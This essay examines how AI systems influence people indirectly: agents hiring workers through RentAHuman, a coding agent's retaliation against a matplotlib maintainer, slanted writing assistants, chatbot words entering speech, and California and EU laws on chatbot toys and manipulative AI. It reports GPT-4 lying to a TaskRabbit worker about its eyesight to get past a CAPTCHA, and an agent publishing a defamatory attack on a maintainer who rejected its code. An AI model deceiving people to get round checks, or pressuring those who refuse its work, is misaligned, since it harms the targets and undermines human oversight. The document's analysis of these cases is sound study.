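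A robot's body may help bystanders and investigators more than it helps the person the robot is talking to. A neighbour can report that a robot has been going from door to door, and investigators can use its number plate to find the owner. But the owner may only have rented the robot out and may know nothing about the model that generates its speech, so a useful register would also have to list who operates the robot and whose model it runs.

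Finding out what a robot said is harder than finding out what a chatbot said, because a chat leaves an exact transcript that the user can keep and show to someone else. Unless the robot records a doorstep conversation, the only record is what people remember. Recording every conversation would solve this but mean some loss of privacy, particularly in people's homes. To learn what the same model had told thousands of other households, investigators would need the operator's logs, just as they would with a chatbot.

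## AI agents that hire people

An AI that can pay a person can act through a body without a robot. RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents book people for physical tasks. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, urges visitors to "Give your AI a body." Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. RentAHuman is also experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator.

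The idea is older than the site. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker then gave it the answer to the CAPTCHA.

### How a booking works

Suppose an agent wants someone to hold an advertising sign on a busy corner. Its developer first connects it to RentAHuman through an interface made for software. The rest goes roughly as follows, according to Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*:

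1. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate.
2. It messages one of them directly, or posts a public listing with instructions.
3. It picks someone who accepts or applies, and RentAHuman holds the money during the job.
4. The worker holds the sign and uploads proof, typically a photo with a time or location attached.
5. The agent checks the proof, which triggers the payment.

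The agent's owner can also do any of this by hand. The home page now has instructions for customers to choose a worker themselves or let their AI choose.

In one of RentAHuman's most popular promotions, a worker stood in the street holding a placard that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign." The site now sells sign campaigns.

### Sign-ups and listings

RentAHuman claimed to have 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. In early December, it claimed on its home page to have more than 787,000 profiles. Signing up is free, so these figures reflect how many people were curious or hoped for work. Becher reports that *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and still heard nothing from any agent.

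There were far fewer jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on 20 February, while the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", the site's word for jobs. A single listing can offer 500 places, and the 303 listings had places for exactly 12,049 workers in total, so the home page was probably counting places. The 11,300 active bounties that Becher reported in March may also be a count of places.

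How much work people have finished is also unclear. Tani said in March that they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. In the February data, 37 listings were marked as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. Some jobs may have left no public record, since an agent can book someone by direct message.

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a smaller marketplace, Human Pages. Two people read every listing and a third settled their disagreements. Excluding advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task left 779 listings. Requesters asked for physical action in only 48.5% of these, even though RentAHuman is a site for renting bodies. They asked for a photo as proof in 37.1% and for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779, and the study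 measured only what they asked for, not what workers did.

Some of the accounts that posted listings had a label saying they belonged to an agent or bot. Their requests looked different:

| What the listing asked for | Agent or bot label (72 listings) | Human label (676 listings) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo as proof | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work or checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
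| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |

The 72 listings came from only 20 account names, and removing the name with the most agent listings reverses the result for repeated work or checks. Field research also made up 41.7% of the agent listings and 7.8% of the human ones, so the gap in requests for physical help may partly reflect what a few customers were researching. It is plausible that agents would ask for physical help more often, since they can't do physical work themselves, but YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis to test on new data.

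### Did an AI write the listing?

The labels are weak evidence that an AI wrote a listing, because users or the platform assign them and nobody checks them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had a "human" label, including all 99 that came through the interfaces for software.

Those 99 listings, 32.7% of the total, are a better clue, but a person can write a listing and send it through a software interface, and an AI can use the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that one account posted 20 listings under three names, one of them "Claude", and that half the gaps between posts were 28 seconds or less. A person is unlikely to have typed the listings that quickly, but could have written them earlier and had a program post them. According to Becher, Rogers found that human founders were closely directing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own AI start-ups.

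The embodied restriction would apply to a listing that an AI decided to post but not to an identical one from a person, so enforcers would need to tell them apart. A company could also try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the AI wrote.

### One sign, two readings

Suppose a café's AI offers a worker, Dana, $25 to hold a sign advertising the café's coffee. She has a 0.6 chance of accepting, and she wouldn't be there without the offer. Each passer-by has a 0.02 chance of going into the café without the sign and a 0.05 chance with it.

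Suppose first that Dana counts as an embodied agent. Then whatever she does on the job is part of *b*, which the fixed-body condition keeps fixed. Passers-by see the same sign whether the AI offered Dana $25 or $50 to hold it, so the condition is met for them.

It works less well for Dana herself. It holds her behaviour fixed, so it can't detect that the AI got her to stand on the corner. It could still detect a change in her beliefs, for example if the AI told her that the café gives its profits to charity. Anyone who wanted to allow the booking would probably have to exempt Dana from the rule's protection while she worked.

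Holding *b* fixed is also harder to imagine when the agent is a person. An engineer can set what a robot does, but Dana might put down the sign and tell people the coffee is bad.

Now suppose that Dana counts as an ordinary member of the public. No robot is involved, so there is no *b* to hold fixed, and the AI's offer is influence by text. It raises the chance that she holds the sign from 0 to 0.6. It also raises each passer-by's chance of going in from 0.02 to

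0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

| Who the offer affects | If Dana is an embodied agent | If Dana is a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| A passer-by | No difference once her behaviour is fixed | A difference of 0.018 |
| Dana | Her actions are held fixed, so the condition can't register the effect on them | A difference of 0.6 |

On the second reading, every successful booking breaks the rule, because an offer is meant to get someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't.

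The first reading allows nearly everything. Dana has a phone, so she could post the AI's words under her own name, message her friends or call strangers. Requests for public posts are already common, making up 15.8% of the listings in YeckehZaare's study. An AI with no text channel of its own could use the channels of as many people as it could pay.

### Possible repairs

A narrower version of the first reading would count only what people in the same place can see or hear. This would allow the sign but not the posts. Robots would need the same limit, because a robot could type an email. But the offer to Dana and every instruction after it would still be text.

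If the rule made an exception for messages about the job, it would allow GPT-4's lie about its eyesight, which most people would want to forbid. Excluding such lies would require someone to judge what the AI says to workers, and a rule about channels was attractive because it avoided those judgments.

Another option is to require the AI to send a robot to hire Dana in person. This satisfies the condition on either reading and limits how many people the AI can recruit directly, but not how many Dana can recruit. If the robot pays her to find ten friends with signs, she can text them all that evening after a single conversation with the robot.

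Counting hired people as bodies also removes most of the limit on scale. Reaching 50 million voters in a week would take a very large fleet of 95,000 robots, but 95,000 people are only about an eighth of the profiles RentAHuman claims. At $30 an hour, the rate in one listing for counting pigeons, employing them for ten hours a day that week would cost about $200 million. Many of the profiles probably belong to people who would never turn up, and many workers would refuse to canvass for a cause they disliked. Their refusal is a check that robots don't provide, at least when the workers know what the job is for.

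Passers-by can see Dana as easily as they could see a robot, but they have no reason to connect her with an AI. The sign reading "An AI paid me" was unusual because it disclosed the AI's involvement.

### Who answers for the sign

Suppose the sign contains a damaging lie about the café next door, and displaying it is a crime. The owner using the AI had only told it to bring in more customers, and Dana believed the sign.

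*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines cases like this, mainly under English law. It describes the workers as "embodied", which matches the first reading of the restriction. A person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is an "innocent agent", and the guilt falls on whoever arranged it. In one case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child without knowing about the poison, and the child died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder.

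Dana is in the wife's position, but software is in Saunders's, and the law doesn't regard software as capable of guilt. The owner didn't intend a crime, and the AI's developer didn't foresee one. Krook concludes that there may be nobody to convict in such a case. Lawyers and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI, its developer and the worker are liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 outcomes is a clear case of liability, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party isn't liable. Five of those nine are for the AI, which can't be liable in any scenario, so including them makes the gap in liability look larger than it is.

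Dana's legal position depends on what she knew. If she suspected something and deliberately didn't ask, a court might treat that as guilty knowledge. But asking may not help her. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who signed up to the site, points out that an agent can divide one purpose into many small errands for different people. Each errand looks harmless, and none of the workers sees the whole purpose.

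Krook also notes that if the user is anonymous, the police may have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, because the worker is the only person they can identify. This weakens the argument that bodies make an AI's influence traceable. Unlike a robot's number plate, which identifies its owner, a hired worker's face identifies someone who may know less about the plan than anyone else involved. The identity checks on RentAHuman make this worse, since almost a third of listings ask workers to prove who they are, while workers often can't tell whether their employer is a person.

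It is also unclear who Dana's contract is with. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, so JURIST suggests that the other party must be the developer, the owner of the account or the platform. Whether she is an employee depends largely on control. The more exactly an algorithm specifies what a worker must do, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. If Dana is an employee, the café would find it harder to deny responsibility for what she did, because employers usually have to compensate people for wrongs their staff commit at work, even when those wrongs aren't crimes.

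JURIST takes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen the principle that the law should look at who actually has control, whatever the paperwork says. The same test might help with the two readings of the sign. A worker who has to stand on one spot and say nothing is quite like a robot body, while one whose only instruction is to make people like the café is an independent person whom the AI has influenced. But exempting only closely controlled workers from the restriction would reward AIs for controlling workers more closely.

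Krook would make users and workers liable for commonly known risks even without proof that they meant harm. This seems fair to the café's owner, who stood to profit and could have asked to see the sign, but it is harsh on Dana, who was earning $25 and had no way to find out what the AI was doing.

Mehta and Deshkumar instead propose changes to the marketplace, such as showing workers whether a listing came through a software interface and requiring a person to approve the riskier listings. With approval, at least someone who could be held responsible would have read the sign before it went up. Other marketplaces would need similar rules, because a rule that covered only sites that advertise to AI agents would miss some of the places where an AI can find someone like Dana. For example, the freelance marketplace Upwork built its service into leading AI tools in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's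 *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026).

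## Influence on people who never used the AI

Dana at least knows that someone is paying her to hold a sign. Most people who pass on an AI's influence weren't hired to do it. They share a link, publish an essay they wrote with an AI's help, or pick up a phrase from a chatbot and use it at work. The people they reach may never have used an AI at all.

Some AIs also contact many non-users directly. Personal agents that send email and make purchases from their users' accounts are now ordinary consumer products, so a plumber may get an email from one about a leaking tap.

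If influence is any difference that an AI's action makes to a person, it includes every indirect effect, however long the chain of causes. A rule about influence therefore needs a point where effects stop counting. Three real examples help show where that point might be: an AI agent's attack on a software developer, experiments with slanted writing assistants, and a change in the words people say aloud.

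### A rejected change to matplotlib

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Programmers download it about 130 million times a month, and volunteers maintain it. One of these volunteers, Shambaugh, wrote four blog posts in February 2026 about his experience with an AI agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the project required any new code to involve a human who understood the change.

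That month, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change that cut the time for one operation by 36%. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh closed the request. He had written up the problem as an exercise for new programmers, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to fix it. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.)

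The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity, and called him a hypocrite because the project had accepted a smaller speed-up from him. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the post in the discussion under the closed request. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's log of the episode, lists these steps under the heading "Counterattack", including creating a "permanent public record". The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting changes to other projects.

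### A rule for one channel

Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the library. But the attack, which Shambaugh thinks was meant to shame him into accepting the code, appeared on a blog the maintainers didn't control.

Even within the project, the rule kept the code out but didn't prevent the comment with the link. By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* told people not to let bots or agents open issues, submit changes or post comments. The maintainers can enforce this by rejecting contributions and banning accounts, but they still have no control over a blog.

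A rule that the recipient enforces covers only what is sent to that recipient. A software project can close its own channels to AI, and a plumber could perhaps filter email from agents, but an AI can still write about either of them elsewhere. The embodied restriction would control everything the AI sends out, so it would have forbidden both the blog post and the code.

Somebody would have to enforce such a limit on the computer where the agent runs. Shambaugh points out that no company could have shut this agent down, because people had already installed the software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. The agent's operator could have shut it down but kept it running for six days after the attack. Nobody else knew who the operator was.

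### What readers and reporters believed

The attack persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His count is informal, he was the target of the attack, and some of those commenters may have disliked the project's rule anyway. Still, it isn't surprising that a one-sided post persuaded people who had read nothing else, especially since checking its claims would have taken much longer than reading them.

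The press coverage added its own errors. On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published a story containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site replaced the story two days later with an apology, in which it said that an AI tool had generated the quotations. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI programs, guesses that the tool couldn't open the page and produced plausible sentences instead. If so, blocking AI programs contributed to the false quotations.

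Shambaugh sees the apology as an example of accountability working, because readers knew which organisation to blame and it cared about its reputation, neither of which was true of the agent.

He also worried that an employer might ask a chatbot about him, and that the chatbot might find the attack and repeat it. When he asked several chatbots to research the story, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two commenters on his blog thought this was because other people had filled the agent's pages with a piece of text that makes one company's models refuse to continue. It is therefore unclear what a chatbot would normally tell the employer.

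### What the operator had asked for

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was supposed to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also supposed to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work without getting messages from it. The blog that carried the attack was therefore originally a way to supervise the agent.

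The operator supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and says they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

The agent's personality file described it as a programming "God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It also included instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

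Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which is good evidence that software was doing the work. But the operator could still have sent a short message at the right moment, and nobody can check an anonymous statement.

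### Suggestions from a slanted assistant

A writing assistant can influence people who never use it. It suggests how a sentence might continue, the writer accepts or changes the suggestion, and readers see the result as the writer's own opinion.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, a language model now long out of date, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

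People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. When surveyed afterwards about their own views, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

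Convenience explains part of the difference in the posts, since the assistants had the most effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the assistants also affected people who took four to six minutes, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model.

The same group has since run two more experiments, with more than 2,500 people in total, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had seen a biased assistant's suggestions, including those who hadn't accepted any, ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale.

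In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a rejected suggestion can still have an effect. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking at each point. Many had stopped working out what they thought and started deciding whether they agreed with the assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

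Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that the odds of a topic appearing in the finished post were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. When they counted only the words that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have written something of their own about loneliness, this would raise the share to 29%.

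Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't strictly causal. An assistant continues whatever the writer has typed, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about it. But people with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, which is harder to explain by what they had already typed.

### Whether warnings help

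Few writers noticed the slant. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion. One said, "I have my free will, I hope." But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

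In the later experiments, the researchers tried a disclaimer like the ones that tell chatbot users to check important information, but Science News reports that people were still very easy to influence. This may be because the disclaimer warns about mistakes, and a slanted suggestion can be accurate. A warning about bias may work better, at least in conversation, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

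Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. This protects the writer, but someone reading a post cannot tell whether its author did the same.

### From the writer to the reader

None of these experiments measured whether the posts changed readers' minds. Jakesch and colleagues describe a chain in which a model influences writers, whose texts then influence others. They had 500 people read sentences from the posts, but only to judge which side each sentence took.

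Some invented numbers show why readers could matter more than writers. Suppose an assistant raises the chance that a post opposes the death penalty from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose also that a reader is 0.05 more likely to oppose the death penalty after reading such a post than after reading one that doesn't. The assistant's effect on each reader is then

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

A shift of one percentage point is tiny, but if 1,000 people read the post, ten more of them will oppose the death penalty on average, even though the assistant dealt with only one person. Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election result.

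A rule limiting AIs to embodied agents would exclude the assistant, because it works through text on a screen. But a robot could read the same suggestions aloud to the writer, who could type them up and publish them without breaking the rule.

### Chatbot words in speech

The longest chains of influence are almost impossible to trace through opinions, because people pick up opinions from so many places. Words are easier to trace because chatbots use some of them unusually often, and researchers can count how often people say them.

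In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied more than a million hours of recorded speech, including talks and podcasts. They treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, meaning an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare behaviour before and after. After the release, people used the words that ChatGPT favours more often in spontaneous speech. Yakura and colleagues conclude that people are absorbing chatbots' vocabulary.

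It is hard to work out what people would have said without ChatGPT. For example, speakers might have used a word 10 times per million words in the year before the release and 14 times in the year after. If its use was already rising by 1 a year, the release can account for at most 3 of the 4 extra uses. The word could also have become fashionable for an unrelated reason around the same time. ChatGPT learned its vocabulary from people, so some of the words it uses often may already have been becoming more common. Because the release affected nearly everyone at once, there is no similar group of English speakers without ChatGPT to compare with.

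Some speakers may also be reading out text that a chatbot wrote, like Gillespie and Corti's echoborgs, without having absorbed anything from it. Studying spontaneous speech reduces this problem, though a speaker who sounds spontaneous may have rehearsed.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared how machine learning researchers write and speak, using more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from conferences in the field. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both the papers' abstracts and the talks. Geng and colleagues thought the effect on speech was just beginning. However, machine learning researchers are not a typical group, and many conference talks follow the wording of a paper.

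Even if chatbots did cause these changes, counting words can't show how many people learned a word from a chatbot and how many from a colleague. Someone who hears the word from a colleague may see no sign that an AI was involved.

More people saying "significant" does no harm, but these studies matter as evidence that words can pass from chatbots into the speech of a whole population without anyone planning it. Opinions might spread in the same way, but the word counts don't show that they do, because people adopt a word much more casually than a view on the death penalty.

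### Where to stop counting

People who record AI incidents already have to decide which effects to group into one incident. The harmed parties listed in *Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the matplotlib case, include Shambaugh, other maintainers, matplotlib's users and users of GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The database records Ars Technica's invented quotations as a separate incident. That seems sensible, but a rule about influence would need a principle for deciding which effects to separate.

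One could count only foreseeable effects, only intended ones, or only those large enough to measure. The table shows roughly how each cut-off would treat these cases.

| Effect | Foreseeable | Intended | Large enough to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Shambaugh | Probably counts | Counts if the agent's aims count | Hard to say, with one target |
| The invented quotations | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Hard to say, with one story |
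| A deliberately slanted assistant | Counts | Counts | Counts for writers, untested for readers |
| An accidentally slanted assistant | Counts if testing would reveal the slant | Doesn't count | Counts if the slant is strong enough |
| Chatbot words in speech | Counts now | Doesn't count | Counts, if chatbots are the cause |

A test of *foreseeability* covers careless operators. Someone who gives an agent a blog, tells it not to stand down and lets it reply without asking can expect a public quarrel eventually. But whether an effect was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. It was easy to foresee that the agent might upset somebody, but almost impossible to foresee that a reporter covering the story would lose a job.

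What people can foresee also changes over time. In 2022, a developer could reasonably have been surprised that suggested sentences change people's opinions, but would find it hard to claim surprise now. A rule that counts only foreseeable effects leaves out those nobody has studied yet, which gives developers a reason not to look unless the rule also requires them to test their systems. The rule also has to specify whose foresight matters, because a very capable AI might foresee effects that its operator couldn't, as in the example of the butler who knew what effect Petrov's breakfast would have.

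*Intention* gives a clearer answer about the attack, if one accepts the agent's log as evidence. In the log, the agent describes the attack as fighting back and plans to monitor whether Shambaugh responds. However, language models learn from many angry blog posts and can easily produce another, so these words are weaker evidence of a plan than they would be from a person. If only human intentions count and the operator's statement is true, none of the attack would count as influence. Operators would even benefit from telling their agents not to ask. An assistant's accidental slant would not count either, although it would affect writers just as much as a deliberate one.

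*Measurable size* gives some odd results, although it sounds the most objective. Researchers can detect a slight change in vocabulary from a million hours of recordings, but they can't run a trial on the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because it targeted one person and there is no comparison group. A strict statistical cut-off could therefore count the more frequent use of a word as influence and exclude a campaign against a named person. It would also miss the assistant's effect of 0.01 on each reader unless somebody ran an enormous experiment.

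AI companies have much of the data needed for experiments that measure an AI's influence on people who never used it. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the main providers have little insight into how those providers configure their assistants, how often they change the settings and what the overall effects are. If only measured effects count as influence, a company can avoid responsibility by not measuring its AI's effects.

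Of the three, foreseeability seems the best basis for deciding who is responsible, as long as developers have a duty to test for likely effects. But it requires judging what people should have expected, and a rule about channels was supposed to avoid such judgments.

A strict version of the embodied restriction wouldn't need a cut-off, because it would stop the posts, suggestions and code before they affected anyone. It would also stop personal agents from shopping online. Suppose millions of them order the same brand of dog food because its website is easiest for software to use, and shops respond by dropping the other brands. People who have never used an AI then have less choice. A developer could foresee this effect without anyone having intended it, and only companies with the sales figures could measure it.

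## California's ban on chatbot toys and Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Lawmakers have already written both kinds of rule. California has banned toys that contain a certain type of chatbot, regardless of how the chatbot affects the children who talk to it. The European Union has banned AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions through any channel. Comparing the two laws helps show how much easier a rule about channels is to enforce, and what is lost by choosing one.

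### What California banned

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the Californian law, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. The state Senate had passed it unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans anyone from making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keeping one for sale, or offering one to a shop. Families may still own these toys and let their children play with them. The text gives no start date, but most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

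A toy is any physical object that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and being able to sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition leaves out:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help
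- bots in video games that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke emotional responses

Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show that legislators changed the definition of a toy. An earlier version covered products that the manufacturer "designed or intended" for children under 18. The final version lowers the age and depends on how a company designs, markets or makes the product, rather than on what the manufacturer intended. This is easier to apply because anyone can check the age printed on the packaging.

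The definition of a companion chatbot is harder to apply than a limit on lead in toy paint, because no laboratory test detects an ability to meet a child's social needs. A company might argue that a toy bear that forgets every conversation can't sustain a relationship and so isn't a companion chatbot. That argument might fail because of the word "including" in the definition, but a court would have to decide.

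The law also leaves unclear what it means for a toy to "include" a chatbot. Large language models usually run in data centres, not inside stuffed animals. A court would presumably still count a bear that connects to one, since otherwise the law would ban almost nothing. But a family could buy a stuffed bear with an ordinary wireless speaker inside and use it to play the voice from a chatbot app on a parent's phone. In that case, neither the toy company nor the app company has supplied both the toy and the chatbot.

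SB 867 uses the penalties from an earlier law, SB 243. Under SB 243, anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Neither law assigns any agency to inspect toys. By comparison, selling a toy contaminated with a toxic substance is a crime in California.

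Two business groups objected to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they *knowingly* sold a banned toy, but the enacted text has no such condition. The Civil Justice Association of California argued that the definition of a toy could cover many products that aren't mainly toys, and that unclear standards would lead to lawsuits. Those lawsuits could also cost the courts a significant amount, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026).

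### The evidence behind the ban

The committee's main evidence about toys comes from the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation that tested four talking toys in 2025. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on GPT-4o, told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It explained how to light a match, but added that matches were for grown-ups. When a researcher brought up sexual kinks, it described several and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

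These tests show that one product's safeguards were very poor, but not how often a child would hear such things, because adults were asking the questions. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker after PIRG published its report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI, which supplied the model, could therefore act against this toy without a new law, at least once someone else had found the problem.

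There is less evidence about how toys influence children. The campaign group Fairplay warns in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that AI toys can take up a child's time by prompting, chiming in and drawing the child back into conversation. It cites a Harvard Business School study that found popular chatbots often manipulate users into continuing to talk. That study was about chatbots in general, though many AI toys use the same models.

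Much of the committee's other evidence comes from chatbots without bodies. The committee describes the suicides of two boys, aged 14 and 16, who had each had long conversations with a chatbot. It also quotes a chatbot encouraging a simulated user, a recovering addict called Pedro, to take methamphetamine. The quotation comes from Williams and colleagues' experiments on training chatbots with user ratings. It is a reason to worry about that kind of training, but it isn't evidence about toys on sale.

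Much of the case for banning chatbot toys rests on what happened with chatbots outside toys, which SB 867 doesn't ban. There are still reasons to treat toys differently. Companies advertise them for children as young as three, who may never have used the internet. Three of the four toys PIRG tested relied on OpenAI's models, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models directly. Children Now, the charity that sponsored the bill, wrote that young children often credit a talking machine with human-like knowledge and authority. These arguments concern age more than embodiment, and would apply equally to a chatbot app for three-year-olds.

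Supporters presented the ban as a precaution that would give the state time to write safety standards. That argument is fairly persuasive if children lose little by waiting. The Californian branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics added that the bill didn't prohibit educational technologies. But the enacted text makes no exception for them, so a toy bear that befriends a child is illegal even if it also teaches spelling.

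### What stays legal on a phone

SB 867 does the opposite of restricting AI to embodied agents, because it bans chatbot toys but doesn't apply to chatbot apps on a child's phone.

Chatbot apps must follow SB 243. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator also needs a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. These rules don't stop a chatbot from begging a child to keep talking between reminders.

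In 2025 the legislature also tried to restrict harmful effects directly. The California Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025) would have forbidden companies to offer children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it out of concern that it could amount to banning the technology for minors. His concern is understandable, because developers can rarely guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of sentence. If withdrawing the product is the only safe way to comply, a rule about effects becomes a ban on the channel.

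Newsom signed a third kind of rule on the same day as SB 867. From 1 July 2027, the law described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that let under-18s use a companion chatbot to take reasonable measures against certain chatbot behaviours. These include discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

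SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change this. A time limit restricts a channel's capacity, as Lampson suggested doing for programs that might leak secrets. Enforcing it doesn't require deciding whether a conversation was manipulative.

SB 1119 seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards them and sets no later date for the deletion, so on California's usual timetable the three-hour reminder would disappear on 1 January 2027, six months before the new safeguards begin.

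### Article 5, condition by condition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques used on anyone. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. They are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how they break down Article 5(1)(a). All of the following have to be true:

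1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
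5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

For Article 5(1)(b), exploiting a vulnerability takes the place of the techniques in the second condition.

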